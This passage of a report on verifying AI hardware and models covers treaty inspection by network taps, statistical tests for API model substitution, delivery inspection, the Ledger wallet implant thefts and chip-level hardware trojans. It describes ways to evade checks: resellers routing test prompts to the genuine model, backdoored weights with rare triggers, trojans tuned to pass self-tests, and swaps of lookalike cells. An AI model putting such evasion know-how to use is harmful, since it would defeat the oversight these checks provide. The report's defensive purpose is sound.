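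In the proposal, simple devices called network taps copy the traffic between the AI servers and hash it. The inspecting state receives only the signed hashes, while the state that owns the servers keeps the readable records. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner must load the matching records onto computers in a sealed room that have no outside connection. There the owner checks the records against the hashes, repeats the computation and discloses only a result in a form both sides agreed on in advance. Each side supplies its own equipment for the critical steps and compares the outputs, so neither has to trust a chip made by the other.

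The system relies on physical monitoring, because someone could otherwise bypass the taps or swap the equipment. The inspector continuously monitors the perimeter, the taps' cabling, who enters the data centre and what they touch, and inspects other components at random. Cankaya regards seals and chips with built-in identities as useful extra layers but doubts they will be enough against a highly capable state in the near future.

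The argument for sampling is that a state that has signed such an agreement would want to keep any cheating secret. According to Cankaya, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. A cheat has to avoid detection every day, so a 3% daily chance of detection adds up to about 95% over 100 days. The deterrent weakens if the cheat can blame each mismatch on a malfunction, and the paper calls for an agreed procedure to settle such cases.

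Cankaya presents the system as a draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Its target cost is less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It is probably weakest against computation that never crosses a monitored cable, so the paper adds other defences, including memory wipes and an accounting of the available computing power. The system also shifts trust from chip makers to guards and inspectors, who could be bribed. Cankaya suggests inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

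A company with its own locked server room already has much of the physical security this requires, and could install just the taps and the separate checking machine. A customer renting servers could not install them, because the provider controls the room.

### Testing a model from the outside

Customers who reach a closed model over the internet don't have its weights, so they can't recompute its outputs. They also lack the full input and the random seed, as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes. A provider could supply a mathematical proof that it ran the right model without revealing the weights, but the most efficient existing system takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce one as the model takes to read the prompt. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that also needs the provider's cooperation but requires less computation. For the Llama 2 model, the provider's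 extra work takes 0.97% as long as running the model, and the customer's check takes 0.12% as long.

Without that cooperation, customers can compare the model's answers statistically with those of a trusted source. The danger is often commercial, such as a reseller substituting a different model for the one advertised. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found their addresses in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 models sold by three of the services. Eleven failed a check for the advertised model's characteristic patterns, and three more differed substantially. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results suggest substitution but don't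 prove it, since an unstable service can also give worse answers.

A cheaper test relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, each model picks some numbers more often than others, and these differ between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) send five such questions 50 times each and compare the spread of answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service. For example, if the official model picks 7 in 600 of its 1,000 answers, the same model should pick it about 30 times in 50. If the reseller's model picks it only 18 times, a standard statistical test shows that chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 1,000 tries. Miao and colleagues combine the results for all five questions into one verdict.

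The 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, depending on the model. Miao and colleagues tried all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. In simulations, it could also estimate the share of requests a reseller was diverting to a cheaper model.

The test produces false alarms when the approved model runs with different settings. Even minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, often caused the approved model to fail, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time. A reseller can also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

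*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sensitive test that customers can use to check whether a service has changed since last week. It uses prompts for which the model gives two possible first words almost equal probability. These prompts produce a mixture of the two words even with the randomness at its minimum, when most prompts always produce the same first word. A slight change to the weights tends to be enough to make one of the two words appear every time. The tester finds such prompts by sending short random ones three times each and keeping those whose answers vary.

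Each check then needs only 15 requests, five prompts sent three times each. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Given one changed and one unchanged model, the method scored the changed one as more suspicious about 90% of the time. The best comparable method did so 61% of the time at that cost. Chauvin and colleagues could not find suitable prompts for roughly a fifth of the services they tried.

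They monitored 53 live services for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), used the probabilities that some providers return with each word. Its hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. When the researchers asked providers about some of these changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details.

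These tests can detect a change but not its cause, which could be an update, a different GPU or an intruder. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. They also cite three incidents that year in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. A customer running hourly checks might have noticed these problems, but only the provider could have established the cause.

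Rare triggers are a problem here too, because five harmless prompts will not contain the attacker's phrase. The test on tied words may still detect the change if the altered weights shift every answer slightly, but an edit like Lazarus, which affects a handful of neurons, could leave the ties intact until the phrase appears. A customer worried about particular subjects, such as medical emergencies, would do better to ask about them regularly and compare the answers with those from a trusted copy of the model.

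## Inspecting hardware on delivery

A component added to a circuit board in transit will not appear in any attestation report. Delivery is the best time to look for one, because the machine holds no weights or passwords yet and its new owner can keep it switched off, or on an isolated network, until the inspection is over.

### Packaging, parts list and chip identities

Before anyone opens the box, the receiving staff should photograph it and compare its seal and serial numbers with a list that the manufacturer sent separately. A list inside the box is of little use because anyone who tampered with the shipment could have replaced it. The custody record, which names everyone who held the shipment and when, should have no gaps. Staff should inspect a crate more closely if it spent four unexplained days in a warehouse, even if its seals are intact.

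This takes a few minutes per box. It catches substituted machines, clumsily opened boxes, and returned goods that a dealer has sold as new. It doesn't catch tampering by somebody who can reseal a box well, or by a factory employee who altered the machine before packing it.

The staff then compare the parts in the machine with the manufacturer's signed parts list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology demonstrated this step with several computer makers in its guide *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34, 2022). At the factory, the maker records the model and serial number of each main part, signs the record and ties it to a unique key in the computer's security chip, so that nobody can pass off one computer's list as another's. When the computer arrives, a program reads the serial numbers from the parts, compares them with the list and reports any that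 don't match, such as that of a doctored network card swapped in at a warehouse.

Comparing the installed parts with the maker's list takes minutes and needs no special equipment, but not every maker supplies such a list, so the buyer should require one in the order. The program that lists the installed parts detects only those that identify themselves. A tampered card may report a copied serial number, and an added component that only taps the board's wiring reports none. Altered firmware could also feed the program false numbers. Staff should therefore run the program from a clean external drive and check some of the results against the labels on the parts.

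Many processors, GPUs and security chips can prove their identity by signing a nonce with a key that their maker has certified, as they do in attestation. A counterfeit chip with a copied serial number will fail this test. In April 2026, a test of this kind exposed a fake hardware wallet, a pocket device that stores the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency. According to crypto.news' *Researcher uncovers fake Ledger Nano S modified to siphon crypto assets*, the price and packaging looked right, but the device failed the maker's authenticity check. The buyer opened it and found WiFi and Bluetooth antennas that the real model lacks.

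The identity test takes seconds per chip. It shows that the chip is genuine but does not check the wires and components around it, and simple parts such as connectors and power regulators have no key to test.

### Images, weight and electrical measurements

Inspectors have to check visually for components that don't identify themselves. They photograph both sides of each board, and a program overlays the pictures on those of a known good unit and marks the differences. This catches added boards, stray wires and chips of the wrong size, but misses anything underneath a chip or inside a part's casing. It also raises false alarms. Manufacturers change their suppliers of small parts, so two untampered boards made months apart can look different.

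The company's rack has 18 trays of processors and GPUs and 9 trays of switches. If two technicians need an hour to open, photograph and close each tray, inspecting the rack takes 54 person-hours. Metal cooling plates cover the largest chips, and removing them risks damage, so most buyers will probably leave them on and not see what is underneath. The robot's computer is a single small board that takes minutes to inspect once its cover is off.

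Weighing hardware costs almost nothing but works only on small devices. A 2-gram implant adds 6% to the weight of a 34-gram wallet. It adds less than 0.01% to a 30-kilogram server tray, which is less than a longer cable would add. An attacker can also remove material from the device to offset the implant's weight.

X-ray images show the copper and solder inside a closed device, so they can reveal an added board and show connections hidden under a chip. Silicon barely shows up, and thick metal cooling plates obscure what is beneath them. An industrial X-ray machine costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it makes more sense for a large operator or a laboratory that serves many buyers than for a company with one rack.

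Electrical comparison works because an extra component changes how a board responds to a signal. An instrument sends small signals at many frequencies into the board's power wiring and records the response, which serves as the board's signature. No two untampered boards have quite the same signature, so the inspector first has to measure how much signatures normally vary.

Suppose that at one frequency, readings from good boards average 40.0 units with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the inspector rejects any board more than three standard deviations from the average, below 38.5 or above 41.5. About one good board in 370 would be rejected by chance. The inspector would catch 99.9% of boards with an implant that raises the reading by 3 units, but only about 2% of boards with one that raises it by 0.5 units. Measuring at many frequencies improves detection, but the effect of a tiny component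 that draws almost no power may still be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between boards. The instrument typically costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the buyer needs new reference measurements from good boards for every type of board.

Researchers have mostly measured detection rates for imaging and electrical tests on boards they altered themselves in the laboratory, so the rates may not hold for an implant designed to evade those tests. A buyer can test its own inspectors by fitting harmless extra components to spare boards and slipping those boards into the queue. If the buyer plants ten such boards and the inspectors find them all, it can be 95% confident only that they catch more than about 74% of similar ones.

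All the comparisons also depend on the known good unit. If one supplier sent both the reference unit and the new delivery, both may contain the same implant, in which case they would match. The reference should come from the maker, or at least from a different batch that arrived by a different route.

The company should connect a machine to its network and load model weights onto it only after the machine has passed every inspection step. A machine that fails should stay switched off in a locked room, because it is evidence and because a supplier who takes it back may sell it to somebody else. Someone whose project is late should not decide whether a machine is admitted. The photographs and measurements of admitted machines are worth keeping as references for later inspections. A machine that passes every step may still have an alteration inside one of its chips, which none of these methods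 is designed to find.

### The altered Ledger wallets

Hardware wallets provide a clear recent example of what these steps catch and miss. Ledger makes wallets that show their owner a 24-word recovery phrase during setup. Anyone who learns the words can rebuild the wallet on another device and take the money. A wallet is much simpler than an AI server, but Ledger's authenticity test, the Genuine Check, relies on a secure chip in much the same way as a server's identity test does.

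BTC-ECHO's *Manipulierte Wallets?* reports Ledger's account of 15 October 2026. Over several months, an organised group bought genuine devices, fitted them with hidden components and put them back on sale through resellers in Southeast Asia. The components captured the recovery phrase as the screen displayed it and sent it to the thieves over a mobile network. According to The Block, the components did not alter the secure chip, the operating system or the owner's transactions.

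On 9 October the thieves emptied hundreds of wallets at once on the Bitcoin, Ethereum and Tron networks. Tom's Hardware's *After a $93 million crypto hardware-wallet supply chain attack* reports that almost all the affected wallets came from CryptoBilis, an authorised Ledger reseller. Ledger ordered CryptoBilis to stop selling and announced the next day that it had found an implant in a customer's device.

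The implant had to work only once, during setup, so the thieves could collect recovery phrases for months without alerting anyone. Zorz (2026) reports in *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* that Ledger's first advice covered people who had bought from CryptoBilis in the previous 90 days, a period that began in mid-July. Bitquery, a cryptocurrency-tracing firm, found that more than 80% of the drained wallets it had traced first received funds in June or later. Some people who bought in June and early July may therefore have needed the warning too.

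Mark Karpelès, the former head of the Mt. Gox exchange, bought an altered device in Malaysia. By his account, quoted by Zorz, it arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed the Genuine Check because its secure chip was real. He said the only reliable way to find the extra circuit board was to open the device. Inspecting the packaging and verifying the chip, the two checks ordinary buyers could easily make, had both failed. Similarly, a GPU's signed report would look the same if somebody had attached a listening device to the wiring around the GPU.

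#### How much the thieves took

Nobody has confirmed a total. Most estimates come from people who trace payments on public blockchains. Asianet Newsable's *Ledger Wallet Spy Implant Scare Spreads To Europe* collected the earliest estimates, and The Block's *Ledger expands hardware hack investigation to Germany, UAE as new cases emerge* (2026) gives later figures. The official figure, in the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Tampered Cryptocurrency Hardware Wallets* (2026), covers only cases that victims reported in Singapore.

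| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanuki42, a security researcher | More than $72 million | The first days | Asianet Newsable |
| Arkham, an analytics firm | Over $80 million | Bitcoin, Ethereum and Tron | Asianet Newsable |
| Specter, an analyst | More than $86 million | Hundreds of wallets | Asianet Newsable |
| Bitquery, by 12 October | More than $93 million | Buyers from CryptoBilis | Zorz |
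| Bitquery, later in October | About $102 million | 335 wallets in Southeast Asia | The Block |
| Bitquery, 18 November | About $1.68 million | 16 wallets in Dubai and Berlin | The Block |
| Singapore police, 28 October | About 3.5 million Singapore dollars | Two cases since 10 September | Singapore Police Force |

The first five figures are successive counts of largely the same theft, so adding them together would count many losses more than once. The tracers have to infer which wallets belonged to victims, and Ledger says it has not fully verified their figures. The Singapore losses come to about US$2.7 million at the exchange rate in The Straits Times' *About $3.5 million lost in S’pore*, and Bitquery may already have counted them. Investigators and the issuer of the Tether currency had frozen more than $10 million within days.

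#### The earlier warnings

After a leak of Ledger's customer data in 2020, criminals mailed some of the customers genuine Ledger wallets with a USB stick hidden inside. Kraken's *Alert modified hardware wallets spotted in the wild* describes one such wallet that started up, charged and looked exactly like an unmodified one. The stick held a fake Ledger program that asked the victim to type in the recovery phrase.

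In August 2025, the buyer of a second-hand Nano X noticed that its battery was smaller than it should be and found the screen-reading implant, a circuit board, beside it. The hardware researcher Joe Grand took one of these implants apart and reported in *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant* (2026) that it monitored the signals going to the screen and recognised the letters of the recovery phrase. Grand advised owners to compare the inside of their device with known good pictures, and to buy directly from Ledger or an authorised reseller.

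Comparing pictures remained good advice, but authorised resellers turned out to be selling altered devices too. The journalist Zetter (2026) reports in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* that Grand told Ledger about the implants in March 2026, seven months before the thefts. By then, all the altered wallets he had seen had come from unauthorised online sellers, most of them short-lived. The attackers then apparently moved to authorised shops, where buyers were less suspicious and sales were higher.

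#### How people found the rest

Once the thefts were public, owners began to open their devices. Johannes, a German user, had bought a Nano X in August from MediaMarkt, a large electronics chain and authorised Ledger reseller. He had lost no money, but he opened the wallet in October and found an implant. He bought a second wallet from another branch and found an implant in that too. Karpelès looked at Johannes's find and judged it an earlier version of the implant he was studying.

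Ledger suggested that resellers might have bought from illegitimate sources or restocked returned devices. A MediaMarkt employee told Johannes that his devices were new and that the shop sent returns back to Ledger. Tom's Hardware's *Store-bought hardware crypto wallets had secret chips installed* reports that at least one device had come through a Europe-wide distributor, though this does not show where the tampering happened. Karpelès noted that the early implants looked handmade, while the later ones appeared manufactured to order. If he is right, the group expected to alter many devices.

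By mid-October, Ledger had examined devices from German shops and warehouses and found no tampering in them. On 18 November it said it was investigating a few altered units in Berlin, and that they belonged to the same campaign as two units reported in Dubai. The two findings are compatible. If one wallet in 200 were altered, inspecting 100 would miss every altered one about 60% of the time, and Ledger would need to open about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same arithmetic applies to a cloud company that opens a sample of its new servers.

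#### What Ledger changed

Ledger suspended sales in seven Asian markets, told its resellers to buy only through authorised channels and banned them from restocking returned devices. Authorised shops may no longer display Ledger's wallets on open shelves and must store them securely until handing them to a customer. These rules make it harder to slip an altered device into a shop, but they do much less against someone who works for a distributor or can open a parcel in transit.

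Ledger's next product, the Atom, will detect attempts to remove its screen or casing, and its main chips will sit in an area with sensors that detect drilling, according to The Block's *Ledger unveils Atom Android device with Solana Mobile integration* (2026). Ledger expects to deliver it from summer 2027. Existing owners still have to rely on Ledger's published pictures of each model's components. A sealed case does not guarantee that a device is unaltered. Grand had said the Nano Gen5's sealed body would make tampering evident, but Ledger has since identified an altered Gen5 in Southeast Asia.

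Ledger says no confirmed case involves a device from its own online shop. This is some evidence that the attackers altered devices after Ledger had sold them, but Ledger is not a neutral source and most owners have probably never opened their devices. Ledger's rival Trezor had no reports of altered devices but decided to cut the number of its resellers from January 2027.

### Reports of implanted servers

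There is much less public evidence of implants in servers than in wallets. The best is a 2010 internal document from the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked by Edward Snowden and published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in May 2014. It describes NSA staff intercepting servers, routers and other network equipment on the way to foreign targets, installing "beacon implants", then repacking it and sending it on. A photograph shows people opening a box with the logo of Cisco, the network equipment maker. Cisco's chief executive protested to President Obama, and the company later shipped some orders to addresses with no visible link to the customer.

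The document establishes that a government did this, but it does not make clear whether the implants were extra components or altered firmware. A buyer could detect an extra component from a photograph, but could detect altered firmware only by measuring the firmware.

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* cited unnamed sources in reporting that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested the company's boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021, but nobody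 has publicly produced one of the altered boards. The attack was technically possible, as the wallets show on a smaller scale, but the claim that it happened remains unproven.

### How Apple admits a server

Apple set out a much stricter delivery inspection when it announced Private Cloud Compute. At the factory, it inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again by comparing data from independent sources, while an outside observer watches. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys only after these checks, and customers' devices will not send requests to a server without one.

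The accounting firm EY audited Apple's controls over this process for the year to April 2026. EY describes a signing session, or ceremony, that may cover thousands of servers. Apple first confirms that it is using an approved version of the checking program, which then runs the same five checks on every server. The program compares each server's software measurements with the public log of releases, and the process is meant to confirm that the server arrived in exactly the state in which it left the factory. A server must pass all five checks before Apple's offline signing system certifies it. The controls require a quorum of several parties, so one corrupt employee should not be able to admit a machine alone. Staff can also repeat a check by hand in case the program is wrong.

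EY concluded with "reasonable assurance" that the controls were effective. It did not test the controls of three outside companies, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, that provide physical security at some of the sites. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year. EY also gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services or on its wider cybersecurity programme, and it warns that well-resourced, persistent attackers may defeat controls of this kind. It wrote the report for a restricted group of readers and accepts no responsibility to others who rely on it.

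Apple's process would have had a good chance of catching an implant like the one in the wallets, because it compares the whole server with a record made before shipping, whereas Ledger's Genuine Check checked only one chip. Apple's process is weakest against tampering at the factory, since an implant added before Apple took its pictures would appear in the reference images. Inspectors would then notice it only if they also compared those images with the approved design.

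The system EY describes runs on Apple's own chips, whereas Apple uses Intel and NVIDIA hardware at Google. For the Google machines, Apple relies partly on its hardware ledger. The ledger would make it hard for an insider to bring in an unlisted server but, like the ownership lists, cannot reveal an implant in a listed one. Apple's announcement of the expansion does not mention imaging Google's servers.

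A company with one rack can ask the maker to photograph the trays before sealing them, since it can't do so itself. The purchase contract could require pictures of every board, a signed parts list and the seal numbers, all sent separately from the rack. It could also name an independent laboratory to open a few trays that the company picks at random after delivery.

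## Looking for alterations inside a chip

A hardware trojan is a change to the chip's own circuits, so neither a photograph of the board nor a hash of its firmware would reveal it. Most trojans have a trigger, which stays inactive until some rare condition occurs, and an effect, such as leaking a secret or producing a wrong answer.

Researchers at the University of Florida built a small hardware trojan to demonstrate VeriChat, their AI assistant for chip engineers. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors*, they hid it in an encryption circuit. When a particular sequence of three bytes passes through the circuit, the trojan leaks the secret encryption key, one bit at a time, through a status light.

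Some trojans have no trigger and add no circuitry. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) discusses an attack that weakens a random number generator by changing the dopants in some of its transistors. Dopants are traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. The generator's 128-bit numbers should be impossible to guess, because servers make encryption keys from such numbers. After the change, an attacker has only about four billion possibilities to try, but the output still passes the standard tests of randomness.

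### How a trojan gets into a chip

A trojan can be inserted at any stage until the foundry finishes the silicon. During design, a dishonest employee could add one, or a supplier could deliver a licensed circuit block that already contains one. Dubrova and colleagues also point to the design software. It has millions of lines of code, so a few extra lines that alter the circuits it produces could easily go unnoticed.

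The designer then sends the foundry a layout, a file that gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single person with access to this file could swap some of its circuits for others, and the foundry's normal process would then manufacture the altered version. A dishonest foundry could also change the chemistry of the transistors, and a packaging firm could seal an extra piece of silicon inside the casing.

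Designers can make a layout harder to alter, for example by leaving little empty space for extra circuits. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to secure layouts for a modern 7-nanometre process against three expert attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

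Nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip the way the wallet thieves added a component to a board. A foundry forms the transistors in the silicon first and then builds many layers of wiring on top, aligning each layer to within a few nanometres. Adding transistors afterwards would mean stripping off the wiring and rebuilding it. Laboratories can cut or join a few wires on a single chip with a beam of ions, as engineers do to correct a prototype, but this is slow and allows too few changes to give much scope for a trojan.

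Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are an exception, because a configuration file sets their circuits after manufacture. An attacker with access to that file could add a trojan at any time. But the owner can sign and hash the file like any other, so software integrity checks apply to it.

An attacker can also replace a whole chip with a doctored one. The printing on the casing is weak evidence of what is inside, because counterfeiters re-mark chips. To replace one of the rack's GPUs, the attacker would need both a foundry to make the doctored version and an NVIDIA-certified key to pass the identity test. A small part without a key is much easier to swap. The identity test would not expose a trojan added at the foundry, because the doctored GPU would receive a genuine key like every other GPU.

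### The odds of setting off a trigger

Chip makers test their products by feeding in inputs and checking the outputs, but a test can expose a triggered trojan only if one of the inputs sets it off. The trigger in the Florida example is three bytes long, so a random input has one chance in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, of matching it.

Testing 17 million random inputs gives about a 63% chance of hitting a 24-bit trigger, and testing 50 million gives about 95%. A machine that tries a billion inputs a second would get through 50 million in a twentieth of a second. But each extra bit doubles the number of inputs needed, so an attacker can easily make the trigger too long to find this way.

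| Length of trigger | Random inputs needed on average | Time at a billion inputs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 17 million | 0.02 seconds |
| 48 bits | 280 trillion | 3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

A tester has to set off the trigger and also notice the effect. The Florida trojan leaks the key through a status light, so a tester who looked only at the encrypted output might see nothing wrong. Other triggers depend on time. A trojan could count a chip's operations and act after several months of use, so no single input during a factory test would set it off.

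Many chips also test themselves at start-up. The self-test feeds a fixed series of patterns through the circuits, compresses the responses into one short number, often 32 bits, and compares it with the expected value. Compression loses information, so an altered circuit can occasionally produce the right number. An attacker who knows the patterns can simulate versions of a trojan until one passes, which takes about two billion attempts on average for a 32-bit number. This is how the altered random number generator passed its self-test.

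Dubrova and colleagues propose choosing the test patterns only after the chip has left the foundry. In one version of their scheme, the customer programs a secret key into the finished chip, and the key determines the patterns. In the other, a remote system supplies new patterns for each test. Either way, the attacker has to design the trojan before knowing which test it must pass. The scheme has to be part of the chip's original design, so it can't help buyers of existing chips.

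### Measuring power, timing and radiation

Even a dormant trojan's transistors draw a little current, and its connections slightly slow the signals on the wires they touch. When it operates, it changes the electromagnetic radiation the chip gives off. A tester can run the same program on a suspect chip and on one known to be sound, then compare these effects, which engineers call side channels.

As with boards, readings differ slightly between sound chips, in this case because the size and chemistry of their transistors vary during manufacture. Suppose sound chips of one type draw 10 watts on average while running a test program, with a standard deviation of 0.2 watts. A trojan that increases power use by 0.01% adds only 1 milliwatt, which is 1/200 of the standard deviation, so a tester would reject chips containing it about as often as sound ones.

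Repeating the measurement averages out errors in the instrument, but a sound chip that draws 10.2 watts because of its own transistors will keep drawing 10.2 watts.

Dubrova and colleagues put the detection limit at trojans between one-thousandth and one ten-thousandth the size of the design. So a trojan in a chip with ten billion transistors would generally escape detection if it had fewer than a million transistors, and it may need only a few hundred.

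Testers can detect smaller trojans by measuring a smaller area of the chip at a time. If an electromagnetic probe picks up mainly one thousandth of the chip, a trojan there that produces 0.01% of the whole chip's activity accounts for 10% of what the probe measures. The tester would then have to scan about a thousand areas, and a trojan whose trigger has not fired may emit too little to register. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) adds that noise makes the readings hard to reproduce and that, on complex chips, they are too coarse to show which circuit is responsible.

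Side-channel tests may be most useful for deciding which chips to examine more closely. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, propose this for microcontrollers, the small processors that run equipment such as pumps and sensors. They record the power use of sound devices running a standard program and train a neural network to recognise the normal pattern. An inspector would send any device that doesn't match the pattern for laboratory examination, which takes days to weeks per device. Because the network is trained only on sound devices, the inspector doesn't need examples of every possible attack, but does need a batch of devices known to be sound.

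### Comparing a chip with its layout

Laboratories get stronger evidence by taking a chip apart. They remove the casing, grind or etch away material until the circuits are exposed, and photograph them with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compares the photographs with the layout. This process destroys the chip, so a laboratory can examine only a sample of any delivery.

Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues published an unusually open test of this method in 2023. Moos had several chips that were made to his own designs. Because trojans can't be added to a finished chip, he edited the design files instead, so that each chip differed from its file in a few places, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The rest of the team then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

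The team tested four generations of chip, which the industry names by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Photographing the 65-nanometre chip alone took 4,225 images, covering about 571,000 standard cells, according to *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* from HGI, the university's IT security institute. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits that each perform one simple operation, and designers build most of a chip by placing and wiring them.

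The team found 37 of the 40 changes. In 24 of the 40, Moos had replaced one standard cell with another. Dorschel and colleagues give the results for these by generation:

| Chip generation | Cells replaced | Found | Missed | Unaltered cells falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 6 | 6 | 0 | 136 |
| 65 nanometres | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 40 nanometres | 6 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| 28 nanometres | 6 | 3 | 3 | 343 |

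The team missed only those three replacements and found the other 16 changes. It falsely flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000. An analyst can recheck 500 cells by eye, but at the same rate a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms.

The trend matters more than the totals because the 28-nanometre generation accounts for every miss and most of the false alarms, and the GPUs in the company's rack are several process generations newer. Puschner and colleagues partly blamed image quality, since a speck of dust on the smallest chip could hide a whole row of cells. They expected cleaner rooms, specialised microscopes and better software to help.

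### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2023 test, used its published images to find out whether better microscopes would be enough. They focused on vias, the tiny vertical connections between a cell and the wiring, which show up as bright dots. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 photographs to remove dust and noise and produce a clean map of its vias. They compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions.

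Most of the clean maps differed, but some were identical, so poor images were not the whole problem. The method could not tell apart five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre set and one pair in each of the 90- and 40-nanometre sets. The 65-nanometre set had no perfect match, though several pairs came close. Most of the lookalikes were opposites, such as a cell that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and a cell that outputs 1 when they agree.

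Swapping such cells could do serious damage. Working on layouts of a small open-source processor called Ibex, Dorschel and colleagues disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of memory reserved for the operating system. They replaced two cells in a 28-nanometre version and three in a 65-nanometre version, without moving any wires. They did not manufacture the altered chips. They acknowledge that a program trying to reach the reserved memory would expose the change, and that a trojan with a proper trigger would need many more altered cells.

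The attacker in this scenario needs write access to the layout as it passes from the designer to the foundry. Signing the layout file and restricting who can open it would remove much of the opportunity. The designer can also avoid the lookalike cells. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert an excluded cell, but it would look different from the cell it replaced.

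The new method also found all 24 replaced cells from the 2023 test. It raised fewer false alarms than the original at 90 nanometres (30) and 28 nanometres (91), slightly more at 40 nanometres (16), and more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where it mistook bright blemishes for vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together.

Neither method would expose a foundry that changed only the dopants, as in the random number generator. Some microscope techniques can reveal dopants, but Dubrova and colleagues cite an estimate that photographing the layer needed to see them costs 16 times as much as photographing a layer of wiring. Dorschel and colleagues exclude this kind of attack and say that no practical defence exists against a foundry that can change anything.

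### Looking through the back of a chip

Infrared inspection leaves the chip intact. Silicon blocks visible light but lets some infrared through, so a camera pointed at the bare back of a chip can photograph the circuits on the other side. Huang (2023) developed a version called IRIS that uses light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres and an ordinary digital camera with slight modifications.

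IRIS can show large and medium-sized blocks of circuitry on the newest chips, but not individual standard cells. A conventional microscope cannot separate features much closer together than half a wavelength, about 500 nanometres here, and a simple lens does worse. The standard cells on these chips are smaller than that.

Huang proposes combining infrared inspection with self-testing. A self-test exercises the small circuits, but a trojan could defeat it with extra circuitry that supplies the expected answers. That circuitry takes up space, so infrared inspection can rule it out if it is large enough to see.

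*On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), a post on Huang's blog bunniestudios, describes how an attacker could, for example, add a few kilobytes of hidden memory to a small chip without making it bigger. The extra power use would be lost in the normal variation between chips, and the memory could stay unreachable until a program sent the right sequence of values. No start-up measurement would detect malicious code stored there.

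Infrared images of the Baochip-1x, a 22-nanometre chip whose design is partly public, show each block of memory, so anyone can count the blocks and compare the total with the published design. Individual memory cells are too small to see. Huang concedes that a foundry insider might hide one extra row in an existing block, and estimates that an attacker could add at most a few dozen bytes without being detected. He thinks such a small gain would rarely justify the effort.

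The Baochip's packaging deliberately leaves the back of the silicon visible. Many other chips sit in opaque plastic or have their backs glued to a metal plate. In large GPUs, the back of the silicon usually faces the cooling plate, so an inspector who removed the plate could in principle photograph it.

### Working without a trusted reference

Engineers call the trusted layout or unaltered chip used in these comparisons a golden reference. NVIDIA has the layouts of its GPUs, but its customers do not.

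A buyer could try to establish a golden chip by measuring the power use of a few dozen chips and then having a laboratory take some of them apart. If the laboratory found no alterations, those chips' readings could serve as the reference for the rest. But the laboratory would need the layout for comparison, and it would miss a trojan added during design because the layout would contain the trojan too.

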